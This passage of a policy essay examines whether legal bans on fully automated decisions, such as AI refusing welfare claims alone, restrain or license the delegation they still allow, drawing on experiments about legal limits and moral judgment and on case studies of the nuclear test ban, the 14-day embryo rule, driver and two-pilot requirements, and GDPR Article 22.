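| Drink-driving | 0.079% blood alcohol | 0.081% blood alcohol | 0.38 to 0.61 |
| Speeding on a motorway | 69 mph | 71 mph | 0.27 to 0.78 |

Crossing the limit lowered the average rating by more than a full step for alcohol sales, the age of consent and cash. The driving laws had less effect, and among the students, speeding showed no statistically reliable jump once the researchers allowed for the general trend. In a separate sample of 248 Chinese students, the jumps were largest for cash and speeding, and drink-driving showed no reliable jump.

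To check whether any prominent number would produce a jump, Lane and colleagues gave another 1,554 people scenarios that also mentioned a limit with no legal force, such as a petition to raise the motorway speed limit to 75 mph. In seven of ten tests, there was no reliable jump at the invented limit. Only one test, on drink-driving, produced a jump as large as the one at the real limit.

They think this happens because breaking a law reveals something about a person's character. In a simplified version of their model, a sale earns a shopkeeper 10 and does 2 units of harm, and shopkeepers differ in how much they mind each unit of harm, θ. A shopkeeper makes the sale if 10 is more than 2θ, so everyone with θ below 5 sells. If the sale is illegal and the expected penalty is 4, only those with θ below 3 still sell. People who sell just past the limit are therefore more callous on average than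 people who sell just within it, even though the harm is the same. The researchers asked 2,767 people about the characters in the scenarios, and respondents generally expected those who had broken the law to be less honest and less trustworthy.

This model predicts weaker effects where people can break the law by accident or the authorities can't measure a breach accurately, which fits the driving results. A missing signature is easy to detect and seldom an accident, so a ban on AI deciding alone could strongly stigmatize leaving the officer out. A rule requiring her involvement to be "meaningful" would probably attach less stigma to nine-second signatures, because nobody can measure how hard she thought.

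### Which side of the limit moved

A jump is a difference between two ratings, so it doesn't show which of them the law changed. Suppose people would rate two nearly identical acts at 0 without any law, and a law then creates a gap of 0.8 between their ratings. These invented figures show three ways that could happen.

| | Just legal | Just illegal |
|---|---|---|
| No law | 0 | 0 |
| The law affects only what it forbids | 0 | −0.8 |
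| Restraining effect | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Licensing effect | +0.2 | −0.6 |

An experiment that measures only the gap can't tell these possibilities apart. Doing so would require ratings from people living without the law, and all five limits were in force. Lane and colleagues designed their experiment to measure the effect at the limit itself, but they acknowledge that laws may also change how people judge conduct further from it. For example, drivers might accept 74 mph when the limit is 70 but not when it is 65.

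Their model doesn't answer the question either, because it assumes that a law conveys no information about what other people approve of. Under that assumption, the shopkeepers who make the legal sale are the same people, those with θ below 5, whether or not a law forbids selling to someone slightly younger. The model therefore implies that a ban doesn't change the reputation of legal conduct, but this result comes from the assumption, not from the experiments.

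For alcohol, the age of consent and cash, ratings of legal acts showed no real difference based on how far inside the limit the acts were. If the law had cast suspicion on acts just inside the limit, selling alcohol to someone one month over 18 should have been rated worse than selling it to someone four months over. This is slight evidence against a restraining effect that fades with distance, although four months is not far from the limit. Participants also rated several legal acts as inappropriate, which suggests that a law doesn't make everything it permits seem respectable.

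A later study by the group, *Equal before the (expressive power of) law?* (Goerges, Lane and colleagues, 2023), again found that laws affect norms, this time with about 4,000 people in Florida and Texas. The researchers varied the race or gender of the people in the scenarios, which made a difference in only one of twelve cases. They did not move or remove a legal limit, so the study doesn't fill the gap.

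*Normative Ambiguity, Social Norms, and the Expressive Power of Law* (Leibovitch and Teichman, 2025) used a similar method with 2,913 people and found that law affects perceived norms most when a situation is ambiguous. The effect shrank when participants received more information relevant to judging the behaviour. Many people may find an officer who glances at each file harder to judge than a machine with no officer. If so, a legal signal could matter most for intermediate levels of delegation, whichever way people interpret it.

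### Comparing a law with no law

*Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes four experiments with 1,053 participants in Canada. They read about acts such as burning a flag or abandoning a shopping cart, set in invented countries so that the researchers could vary whether the act was illegal. Participants judged the same act more wrong when told it was illegal than when told it was "not illegal", even if the law came from a totalitarian government. This effect did not hold reliably when local people's views conflicted with the law.

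These experiments compared how people judged the same act when it was labelled "illegal" and when it was labelled "not illegal". They didn't test whether banning one act changes how people judge a milder one. The "illegal" label may have made the act look worse, or the "not illegal" label may have made it look better. The second effect would support the licensing view.

Some research on real changes in the law suggests that their influence can spread beyond the conduct they regulate. Chen and Fillin-Yeh (2025), in *Shaping societal norms*, had data-entry workers transcribe news reports of either progressive or conservative American court decisions on obscenity. Those who transcribed the progressive decisions developed more liberal sexual attitudes and changed their view of what others found acceptable, though they didn't report behaving differently. If attitudes to AI work similarly, a ban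 on machines deciding alone might make people more cautious about AI in general, but they might still delegate just as much.

*How Laws Affect the Perception of Norms* (Galbiati, Henry and colleagues, 2020) used daily surveys from around the start of Britain's first Covid lockdown. It found that the lockdown law drastically changed what people thought others expected of them, mostly by giving them information about the norm. Lane and colleagues' model leaves out this channel, through which a ban could change the reputation of conduct it doesn't cover. But the effect may be weaker for a rule about benefits software, which might get a day of news coverage, than for a lockdown that hardly anyone in Britain could have missed.

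A law may fail where a group's norms oppose it. In *Norms Can Be More Powerful Than Law*, Sunstein says that Australia's ban on social media for children isn't working because teenagers' norms, and especially their fear of missing out, counteract it. If people in an office admire officers who clear their queue quickly, that norm could counteract a ban's message in the same way.

### Slow change and rare cases

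Two lines of research on how judgments drift over time support opposite predictions about a ban. In 2009, Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman reported four laboratory studies in which participants had to catch other people cheating. In one task, participants decided whether to approve estimates of the money in a jar made by someone who had a reason to exaggerate. They were more likely to accept inflated estimates that had risen gradually over many rounds than ones that had risen suddenly. An inspector might likewise overlook a gradual fall in the time officers spend on each file.

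The finding needs some caution, partly because Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had falsified data in four other papers, which she denies. Nils Köbis and colleagues also found the reverse pattern in four experiments on people's own conduct, published in 2017. Participants were more likely to take a large bribe-like advantage when it was offered all at once than when they had first worked up through smaller ones. Both findings could hold, since people may fail to notice someone else's conduct gradually getting worse and still find it easier to commit one big transgression themselves than a series of small ones.

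*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found that people widen a category when clear examples of it become rare. Participants judged whether dots ranging from purple to blue were blue. When the share of blue dots fell from half to 6%, they began to call some purple dots blue. The same happened with threatening faces and unethical research proposals. When unethical proposals became rare, participants started rejecting proposals they would earlier have approved. Warning people about the effect, or paying them to resist it, didn't prevent it.

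By this logic, a ban that makes fully automated refusals rare could lead people to count refusals that a person signs after nine seconds as automated too. The ban would then have a restraining effect even if nobody agreed with its purpose. This effect requires the clear cases to have been common before the ban. A ban on machines launching nuclear weapons can't make such launches rarer, since there have never been any.

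Replication results are mixed. Transparent Replications (2024), a project that repeats recent psychology studies, failed to reproduce a version about women's body image. It tested 201 people, compared with 419 in the original, and the original researchers agreed that the design should have included more of the ambiguous bodies on which the effect depends. Ammalainen and Eppinger, in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite evidence that older adults in particular may not widen their categories. Levari argued in a 2022 paper that an older theory, in which people judge each item by where it falls among those they have recently seen, can explain the effect.

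Research on visual search suggests the opposite. As Cox notes, people are more likely to miss a target that rarely appears, such as a weapon in a luggage scan, partly because they stop looking sooner. Levari's participants had to judge every dot, but an inspector who hasn't found an illegal refusal in two years may open fewer files.

A ban on AI deciding alone could cause both kinds of drift. As fully automated refusals disappeared, people might begin to count other refusals as fully automated too. Meanwhile, officers' scrutiny of the remaining cases might decline slowly enough that people came to accept it. The wider definition seems more likely to take hold among people who keep examining individual cases, such as judges and welfare lawyers, while gradual acceptance seems more likely inside the office.

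### How firmly people hold to the nuclear taboo

Much of the American public would set aside even a prohibition as famous as the one on nuclear weapons if using them gave a military advantage. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a strike on an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory. When nuclear and conventional weapons were equally likely to destroy it, about 19% preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike had a 90% chance of success and the conventional one only 45%, just over half preferred the nuclear strike.

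In a 2017 follow-up, *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino described a war in which continuing an invasion would kill 20,000 American soldiers. About 56% of respondents preferred to end the war with a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. When the strike would kill two million civilians, about 48% still preferred it.

These surveys are evidence against a strong restraining effect. If people will give up the nuclear taboo when a nuclear weapon would work better, a new ban on automated refusals probably won't make them reject a useful recommendation system on principle. But Tannenwald's evidence for the taboo comes largely from people who might have had to order a strike, a decision the survey respondents have never faced.

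The follow-up also touches on her claim that the taboo shields conventional weapons from scrutiny. Support was higher, at about two-thirds, for a conventional bombing campaign than for a nuclear strike that would kill the same 100,000 civilians. The taboo could have produced this gap by making conventional bombing more respectable or only by making nuclear weapons less so and, as with the speed limits, the gap doesn't show which happened.

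### Attitudes to AI making decisions

Even without a ban, people prefer AI that supports human decisions to AI that decides alone. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich on AI in public administration. Participants saw AI as more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them, and they consistently rejected fully autonomous decisions. So acceptance of AI recommendations in a country with a ban isn't, by itself, evidence of a licensing effect.

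People can also approve of AI while feeling that they are losing control. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* reports a British experiment that gave people descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions made either by officials or with AI. Descriptions that stressed AI's efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. When they stressed that nobody could assess, reverse or challenge the AI's decisions, both fell sharply. This suggests that learning about a system can change people's minds considerably, with or without a legal limit.

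Attitudes also shift for reasons unrelated to bans. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two representative Swiss surveys, one from before the release of ChatGPT and one from after. The share of people who found AI "not acceptable at all" in the decisions described rose from 23% to 30%, and the share who wanted people alone to decide rose from 18% to 26%. If Switzerland had banned solely automated decisions between the surveys, supporters could easily have credited the ban with the change. The result also goes against Hartzog's expectation that people get used to intrusive technology, at least over this short period.

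A ban can hardly change the public's view of what it leaves legal if people don't know where the line is. The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act* takes its title from a survey of 1,001 people. Even people asked about the details may not draw the same distinctions as lawmakers. *Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification* (2024) found that Germans' opinions didn't follow the draft Act's division of biometric systems into prohibited and high-risk uses. Those who thought the technology was discriminatory wanted to ban it for both kinds of use.

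Zou, Zufall and colleagues (2026), in *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, asked 1,421 people about 48 AI systems. Respondents saw moderate risk in every system and wanted all of them regulated but none prohibited. This is a problem for both views of how a ban affects the public, because both assume that people treat the forbidden category as special. However, officials, vendors and lawyers do know where the legal limit is and decide how much an office delegates, and none of these surveys focused on them.

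People's predictions about their own reactions give the licensing view some support. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 72% of the British public said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2022/23. If they are right, a ban could reassure them into accepting more delegation. But the question was about regulation in general, which could include close supervision of the delegation that stays legal, and people often predict their own reactions badly.

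*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to choose between pairs of proposals for AI rules that differed in their purpose, in whether governments or technology firms drafted them, and in whether they applied nationally or internationally. Neither it nor any of the other studies of AI attitudes described here varied whether a ban was in force. There seems to be no published experiment in which some people learn that AI may not refuse claims alone, others learn that no such rule exists, and both groups judge the officer who signs after nine seconds.

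## Four technology bans and what grew beneath them

Governments have set strict limits on other technologies for long enough to show what can happen to the activities they still allow. In 1963 three nuclear powers banned bomb tests everywhere except underground. Britain has limited research on human embryos to their first 14 days since 1990. A 1968 treaty required every vehicle to have a driver, and airlines may not fly large passenger aircraft with fewer than two pilots. The driver and pilot rules come closest to a ban on delegation, because both stop people from handing a whole job to a machine.

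For each ban, we ask how clearly it defined what it prohibited, whether anyone yet wanted to do that, whether the ban held, and what developed within the limits it set.

### Nuclear tests went underground

During the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested most of their bombs in the open air, and fallout turned up in milk and in children's teeth. The three countries first tried to ban all tests, but they couldn't agree on how to detect underground explosions, so the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The line was sharp, since nobody can mistake a nuclear explosion in the air for something else.

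All three countries had been eager to test above ground until shortly before they signed. But the treaty was fairly easy to keep, because they could go on developing warheads by testing underground. The yearly counts below come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 | 55 |
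| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 | 71 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 | 178 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 | 2 | 60 |
| 1965 | 38 | 14 | 1 | 58 |
| 1966 | 48 | 18 | 0 | 76 |
| 1967 | 42 | 17 | 0 | 64 |
| 1968 | 56 | 17 | 0 | 79 |
| 1969 | 46 | 19 | 0 | 67 |

The three powers paused testing informally in 1959 and 1960, then rushed to catch up. Because of these swings, the treaty's apparent effect depends on which years we compare. Between the six years before 1963 and the six years after it, the three signatories' tests fell slightly, from 417 to 372. But between 1951–1963 and 1964–1976, they rose from 584 to 693.

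The treaty had a much clearer effect on where they tested. Atomic Archive's *Total Nuclear Testing Yields*, combined with the yearly counts, shows that the Soviet Union tested only two bombs underground before the treaty and 494 afterwards.

Some of that growth was part of the deal. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff would support the treaty only with safeguards, including an ambitious and continuing programme of underground tests, and President Kennedy promised such a programme to win over the Senate. This is an unusually direct licensing effect, because the government agreed to do more of what the ban allowed in order to get it passed. A welfare ministry could strike a similar bargain, giving up automated refusals in return for money to put AI recommendations in every office.

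Fallout declined after 1963, and so did public concern about testing, much as Schraub's account of sticky slopes would predict. Governments took another 33 years to agree on a treaty against all tests. But they had failed to agree on one before 1963, so the partial ban may not have delayed a full one.

The ban on atmospheric testing held, and countries that had never accepted it came to respect it. No signatory has tested in the atmosphere since 1963. France and China refused to sign and together carried out 73 atmospheric tests, a few of them before the treaty, but France moved its testing underground after 1974 and China did the same after 1980. North Korea isn't a party either, and it has tested only underground.

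The major powers eventually curbed underground tests too. A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet tests to 150 kilotons. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Testing 101 Fact Sheet* (2022), the Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. The treaty against all tests opened for signature in September 1996 but has still not come into force, because nine states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. The major powers therefore stopped without a binding ban, after the end of the Cold War gave them less reason to test. That fits the competition argument better than the idea that the 1963 ban gradually made people reject the tests it still allowed.

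### The first 14 days of an embryo

The 14-day rule began as a compromise. The first baby conceived by IVF was born in 1978, and people feared what scientists might do with spare embryos. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a limit of 14 days. Bristows' *Human embryo research* explains that this limit falls before the appearance of the primitive streak, a band of cells that marks where the body will form. Until about then, an embryo can split into twins.

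Parliament put the limit into law in 1990. Research must stop at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first, according to HFEA, which regulates fertility treatment and embryo research in Britain. Warnock accepted that the exact number was somewhat arbitrary. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her reason for wanting one anyway: "everyone can count up to 14".

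When the 14-day limit on embryo research became law, scientists had no way to keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for that long (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, 2026). In 2016, teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos alive for almost two weeks, then ended the experiments because of the limit. No federal law required the New York team to stop, so the limit had by then become a professional norm in the United States.

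Pressure to extend the limit soon followed. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed work beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research, but still wanted public discussion and special review before any such work began. At a conference in 2024, HFEA's chief executive announced that the regulator had recommended extending the limit to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). In a speech on the decision, recorded by HFEA, the chief executive acknowledged that some opponents reject all embryo research, while others want scientists to learn more about the first 14 days before going further.

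In December 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended a slightly longer limit of 30 days. The extra time would let researchers study how the neural tube closes, a process that goes wrong in spina bifida. Parliament has not acted on either proposal, so the legal limit is still 14 days.

The 14-day rule has lasted 36 years, but for the first 26 years nobody was able to break it. Within a decade of scientists becoming able to, both the regulator and the country's leading bioethics body wanted to double the limit, though they still wanted a clear one. The Nuffield Council would keep a fixed maximum in law and also require researchers to justify a time limit for each project that goes past 14 days. HFEA would enforce each project's limit as a condition of its licence.

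Embryo research grew within the 14-day limit, and the limit probably helped it grow. In 1985 a large majority of MPs supported a bill to ban research on embryos altogether, but the bill ran out of time. The 14-day limit reassured enough of them that Parliament voted in 1990 to license the research instead. As with the test ban, politicians approved the limit and the permitted activity as parts of one settlement.

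PET, a British charity that supports embryo research, says the limit also "dissuades researchers from pursuing projects that even approach 14 days" because permission and funding are harder to get. PET wants a longer limit, so it has a reason to stress the drawbacks of the current one, but the claim is plausible. Embryos don't develop on an exact schedule, and a researcher who lets one grow too long could face prosecution, so the safest course is to stop several days early.

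This kind of restraint comes from fear of crossing the line by accident. It wouldn't do much in the welfare office, where an officer either signs a refusal or doesn't. But a rule requiring at least ten minutes of attention per file might make managers aim for twelve, to be safe.

Research on embryo models has also grown up outside the rule. Scientists grow these structures from stem cells, without egg or sperm, to imitate an embryo. In 2023 Jacob Hanna's team at Israel's Weizmann Institute described one that resembled a human embryo at about 14 days. The British limit doesn't apply to embryo models, though researchers and ethicists drew up a voluntary code for them in 2024. Starr (2026), in *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?*, reports an ethical framework proposed by Naomi Moris and colleagues. The limit gives scientists one reason to use models, but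 they would have other reasons without it, because real embryos are scarce and laboratories can make models in large numbers.

### A driver in every vehicle

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic set common traffic rules so that people could drive from one country to another. It required every moving vehicle to have a driver, defined a driver as a person, and said that drivers must always be able to control their vehicles or guide their animals. This amounted to an accidental ban on driverless cars, since the drafters were describing driving as it was and no carmaker was close to building a driverless car.

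The ban began to matter when carmakers developed systems that could brake and steer, because a car that corrects its own course arguably takes some control away from the driver. The convention's members therefore approved an amendment, in force since March 2016, that allows these systems if they meet the United Nations' technical rules or if the driver can override them or switch them off. On the ladder of delegation, this allowed the car to decide unless the driver overruled it.

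The next step let drivers stop watching the road for a while. In June 2020 a United Nations forum adopted the first binding international rules for cars that keep themselves in lane without supervision. Mondaq's *UN Regulation on Level 3 Lane Keeping System* lists the original conditions. The driver had to stay belted in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The car could drive itself only at 60 km/h or less, on roads that were closed to pedestrians and cyclists and had a barrier between opposing traffic.

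The forum soon loosened these conditions. It extended the rules to lorries and buses in November 2021. It then allowed automatic lane changes and raised the speed limit from slow-traffic speeds to 130 km/h, full motorway speed, as Future Transport-News' *UN Regulation increases automated driving speed limit to 130km/h* reports.

Meanwhile, Belgium, France, Luxembourg, Portugal, Russia, Sweden and Switzerland had proposed changing the driver requirement itself (Tractatenblad, the Dutch treaty series, 2021). Their amendment, Article 34bis, took effect on 14 July 2022 (Verdragenbank, *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis*).

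The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021) keeps the requirement that every vehicle have a driver, but adds that the requirement "is deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with technical regulations and national law. The provision applies only within the territory of a country that has such laws, so no member has to accept driverless cars because its neighbour does.

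The 1968 sentence is still there, but a machine can now meet a requirement that once meant a person. Anyone who checked only the wording would miss the change. The British test of "meaningful human involvement" could change in the same way while its wording stayed the same.

In June 2026 the United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must make a documented case that their systems are safe. In about ten years, international rules had gone from requiring a switch the driver could reach to accepting cars with no driver.

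This looks like a slippery slope of the kind Volokh describes. Each set of rules produced testing methods, data recorders and expert committees that made the next set easier to write. But governments amended the treaty openly, and manufacturers had to prove more to get broader permissions. It was a failure only if the driver requirement was worth keeping, and governments were right to give it up if automated cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

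The law first tolerated forms of automation less extreme than those it banned, and later required some of them. Since July 2022 the European Union has required new car models to have automatic emergency braking, lane-keeping systems and devices that warn drivers about their speed. It did this because these systems prevent crashes, not because the convention had made them acceptable.

European law also requires new car models to warn drivers who seem drowsy or distracted, in an attempt to protect real control as well as formal control. A camera can at least detect whether a driver is looking at the road, which is easier to check than a welfare officer's thinking.

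### Two pilots in every airliner

The rule requiring pilots has held up better against automation than the rule requiring drivers. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) states that "the minimum pilot crew is two pilots" for American airlines, and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, says European rules require at least two on large commercial aeroplanes. Because both rules set a number, anyone can check compliance by counting the pilots.

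Pilots once wanted crews of more than two. In 1939 the main American pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association, called for at least three pilots on aircraft over 25,000 pounds and a fourth on flights of more than 1,500 miles, according to the union's *History of Pride*. After the Second World War, a long-distance airliner might carry two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Airlines then dropped the navigator and the radio operator as better instruments and radios replaced them.

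The flight engineer lasted longer, partly because of another sharp line in American rules, which from 1948 required an engineer on airliners heavier than 80,000 pounds. Regulators dropped that threshold in 1965 and began to set crew sizes by workload. The Boeing 737 needed only two people, but the unions insisted on a third, and United Airlines flew it with three until 1981. The Boeing 757 nearly kept a third seat as well (Key.Aero, *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*).

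After a strike threat, President Reagan's administration appointed the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement (1981), which concluded that two people could safely fly the new DC-9-80 airliner. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* called this a blow to the union. The union accepted the decision, and within a decade manufacturers had stopped designing airliners with a seat for an engineer.

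The two-pilot minimum did not protect crew members beyond the two pilots. Crews shrank to two and stopped there, like Schelling's retreating troops at the river. The minimum has held for more than forty years since the last big reduction, while computers have taken over much of the work.

#### The attempt to fly with one

Travel Tomorrow reports that Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for permission to leave one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise while the other rested. Both would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing. Because airlines currently carry extra pilots on long flights so that everyone can sleep, the change could save them a good deal of money.

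Supporters hoped to see such flights by 2027 or 2028. In January 2025, EASA postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). In June, AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported the agency's conclusion that an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. The study behind this conclusion, including the risk assessment by Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025, *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*), drew on workshops, surveys and flight simulators.

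EASA worried that a pilot alone at the controls might fall ill or doze off without anyone noticing, and that a colleague woken in an emergency would need time before they could think clearly. Toilet breaks were another concern, as was the loss of cross-checks, in which each pilot catches the other's mistakes.

EASA kept the two-pilot rule because the companies that wanted to change it had to prove that flying with one pilot was as safe as flying with two, and nobody had shown this. It did not find that flying with one pilot was unsafe. In a benefits office, by contrast, managers can usually introduce a new system unless someone shows that it does harm, and claimants rarely have the data to do so.

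The agency left open the possibility of smaller crews. It said that a "smart cockpit" able to monitor the pilots and reduce their workload might one day make new arrangements possible, but that manufacturers must first prove the technology in flights with two pilots. Cockpits built to help two pilots would then provide the evidence for flying with one, much as an office that installs decision support later finds that full automation requires only one more step.

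Even that route has stalled for now. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) lists the reduced-crew research as complete and the work on smart-cockpit rules as on hold, without giving a reason for the pause.

The pilots' union ALPA warned in its *RCO Update* (2025) that the pressure to fly with fewer pilots had not ended. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation joined the pilots' campaign to keep two pilots on the flight deck. Its members include cabin crew, air traffic controllers and ground staff, and defenders of bright lines hope for this kind of alliance. In ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, the president of a flight attendants' union says workers draw the line at two pilots "for all of us".

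A smaller case shows that regulators can tighten such a rule. For about forty years the American regulator, the FAA, let some Cessna Citation business jets fly with one pilot under an exemption. In September 2026 it withdrew the exemption and restored the simpler rule. The change affected about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The agency cited safety and "widespread noncompliance" with the exemption's conditions (Godlewski 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). Aviation groups questioned the decision and asked to see the data (Ryan 2026, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*).

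#### What the two pilots do

The rule fixes the number of people in the cockpit but not how much they do, and autopilots fly most of a typical airline flight. In 2009 an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic after its autopilot disconnected and the crew, suddenly flying by hand, stalled it. Four years later the FAA urged airlines to give pilots more practice flying manually because it feared heavy use of automation was eroding their skills.

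AI is likely to take this further. The first general rules on trustworthy AI are due in 2027 under EASA's plan. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that in September 2026 developers showed EASA their systems for supporting cockpit decisions. Two people could remain at the controls of every airliner while software proposed nearly everything they did.

The two-pilot rule probably didn't cause any of this. Autopilots spread because they saved effort and made flying safer, and they were already spreading when crews were larger. But the unions' position hints at the reassurance that Volokh describes, in which pilots who trust the rule feel able to welcome new systems. ITF's aviation director says workers aren't against new technology, provided that AI and automation "support a two-pilot crew".

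Two pilots who watch an autopilot keep more real control than an officer who confirms four hundred refusals an hour. The pilots train for failures, regulators test them regularly, and they could die if they miss something serious. A law that only requires a certain number of people can work well under these conditions.

### Comparing the four

| | How sharp was the line? | Did anyone want to cross it at the time? | Did it hold? | What grew below it? |
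|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests (1963) | Very sharp | Yes, but they could test underground instead | Yes among signatories; France and China later stopped atmospheric tests too | Underground tests |
| Embryo research (British law, 1990) | Very sharp | No; nobody could grow an embryo that long | Yes so far; proposals for 28 and 30 days await a decision | Licensed research, and embryo models outside the rule |
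| A driver in every vehicle (1968) | Sharp until "driver" needed redefining | No; driverless cars weren't practical | In words only; since 2022 an automated system can satisfy it | Driver assistance, some of it now compulsory |
| Two pilots in every airliner | Very sharp | Not for one-pilot airliners; manufacturers applied for one-pilot cruising from 2019 | Yes | Autopilots and cockpit software |

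Permitted activity grew in all four cases, but the ban clearly contributed to that growth in only two. Kennedy promised more underground tests to get his treaty, and British MPs accepted embryo research partly because it came with a limit. In both cases the licensing effect came from a bargain that politicians made when they adopted the ban. It did not depend on the public slowly coming to see the permitted activity as respectable, the mechanism that most arguments for the licensing view predict.

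If that pattern holds generally, the best time to look for a licensing effect is while legislators are negotiating a ban. A government might promise vendors not to restrict AI recommendations, or it might pay for systems that make them. Campaigners could object to such terms before the vote, but they can do little about a gradual change in attitudes.

The restraining effects are more modest. Some scientists apparently stop growing embryos well before day 14, and an American laboratory kept to the 14-day limit though no federal law required it. France and China eventually stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But people mostly extended the original limits to new countries or kept a safe distance from them. There is little sign that they came to dislike what the limits allowed.

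The technology partly explains why the pilot rule held and the driver rule gave way. A driverless car that can't handle a situation can usually stop at the roadside, but an airliner has to keep flying until someone or something lands it. Driverless taxis already carried passengers in several cities when the United Nations adopted its 2026 regulation, while no airline flies passengers without pilots. The sharpness of the rules doesn't explain the difference, because both originally required a person anyone could see.

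The people affected also had different interests. Pilots are few, well organised and able to ground an airline. Most drivers have no driving job to protect and would gladly read during the journey. Claimants whose benefits depend on an officer's judgment have less power than pilots, and the officers may be glad to get through their queue faster. A ban on delegating welfare decisions may therefore have weaker defenders than the two-pilot rule.

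### Remembered lines and forgotten ones

People remember these bans because they lasted or because someone is now trying to change them. The nuclear taboo and the ban on blinding lasers have become standard examples for the same reason. A list of famous bans will therefore tend to make bans look more durable than they are.

The 80,000-pound rule for flight engineers was as clear-cut as the two-pilot rule, but hardly anyone outside aviation has heard of it. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 also kept humans involved in running a machine. It required three people to accompany any self-propelled vehicle on the road, one of them walking ahead with a red flag. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 and exempted light vehicles from all these requirements in 1896. Today people mention the law mainly as a joke about overcautious regulators.

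The choice of cases may also be biased in the other direction. If a ban stopped a technology so early that no industry grew around it, nobody would write about what happened below the line. Historians could reduce both biases by starting with a complete list, such as every staffing rule that American states had in force for railways, lifts and aircraft in 1950, and checking whether each rule survived. Four cases chosen for their fame can show how a line holds or fails, but we can't use them to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

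### The missing comparison

A larger problem is that we don't know what would have happened without the bans. There was only one Cold War, so we can't compare it with one in which testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere stayed legal.

Cars allow a rough comparison. The United States never joined the 1968 convention, and Waymo opened a taxi service with nobody at the wheel to the public in Arizona in 2020. In 2021 Germany, which had joined, passed a law allowing driverless vehicles in approved areas. The convention may have slowed Europe down, but its wording probably mattered less than whether governments wanted driverless cars and whether local firms could build them. The United States belongs to an older treaty, from 1949, that also says every vehicle must have a driver, and Arizona's officials allowed the service anyway. American companies also had far more money to spend on the technology.

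Driver assistance, which fell short of what the 1968 convention banned, spread on both sides of the Atlantic. The United States was outside the convention, but American carmakers agreed in 2016 to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all new cars. Drivers accepted the same devices under different treaties, which is evidence that the ban neither greatly sped up nor greatly slowed their spread.

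American aviation rules allow a comparison within one country. eCFR's *Composition of flight crew*, which covers smaller commercial aircraft, requires a second pilot on those with ten or more passenger seats. Below that size, an operator flying on instruments can often get permission to use an approved autopilot instead of the second pilot. Regulators were therefore willing to let a machine replace a pilot where no absolute rule prevented it, which suggests that the two-pilot minimum itself helps keep the second pilot on larger aircraft. But an airliner crash kills far more people than the crash of a nine-seat aircraft, so regulators might have insisted on two pilots for airliners anyway.

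## Rules against decisions made by machine alone

In 1978 France made it unlawful for an office or company to judge a person's behaviour by computer alone. The EU adopted a similar rule in 1995, now Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. No other ban on extreme delegation to computers has such a long record, and few are more similar to the ban in the welfare office.

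### From a French statute to Article 22

Under the French law, a court could not base a decision about someone's behaviour even partly on an automated profile. In Schelling's terms, this was a rule of "no gas". Government offices and companies had a rule of "some gas", since they could use a profile as long as it was not the only basis for the decision.

In 2018 France relaxed the rule for offices, letting them fully automate some individual decisions if they could explain how the algorithm worked. The rule for courts is still in force. Schelling's argument predicts this outcome, although courts also had less to gain from automation than offices with millions of files.

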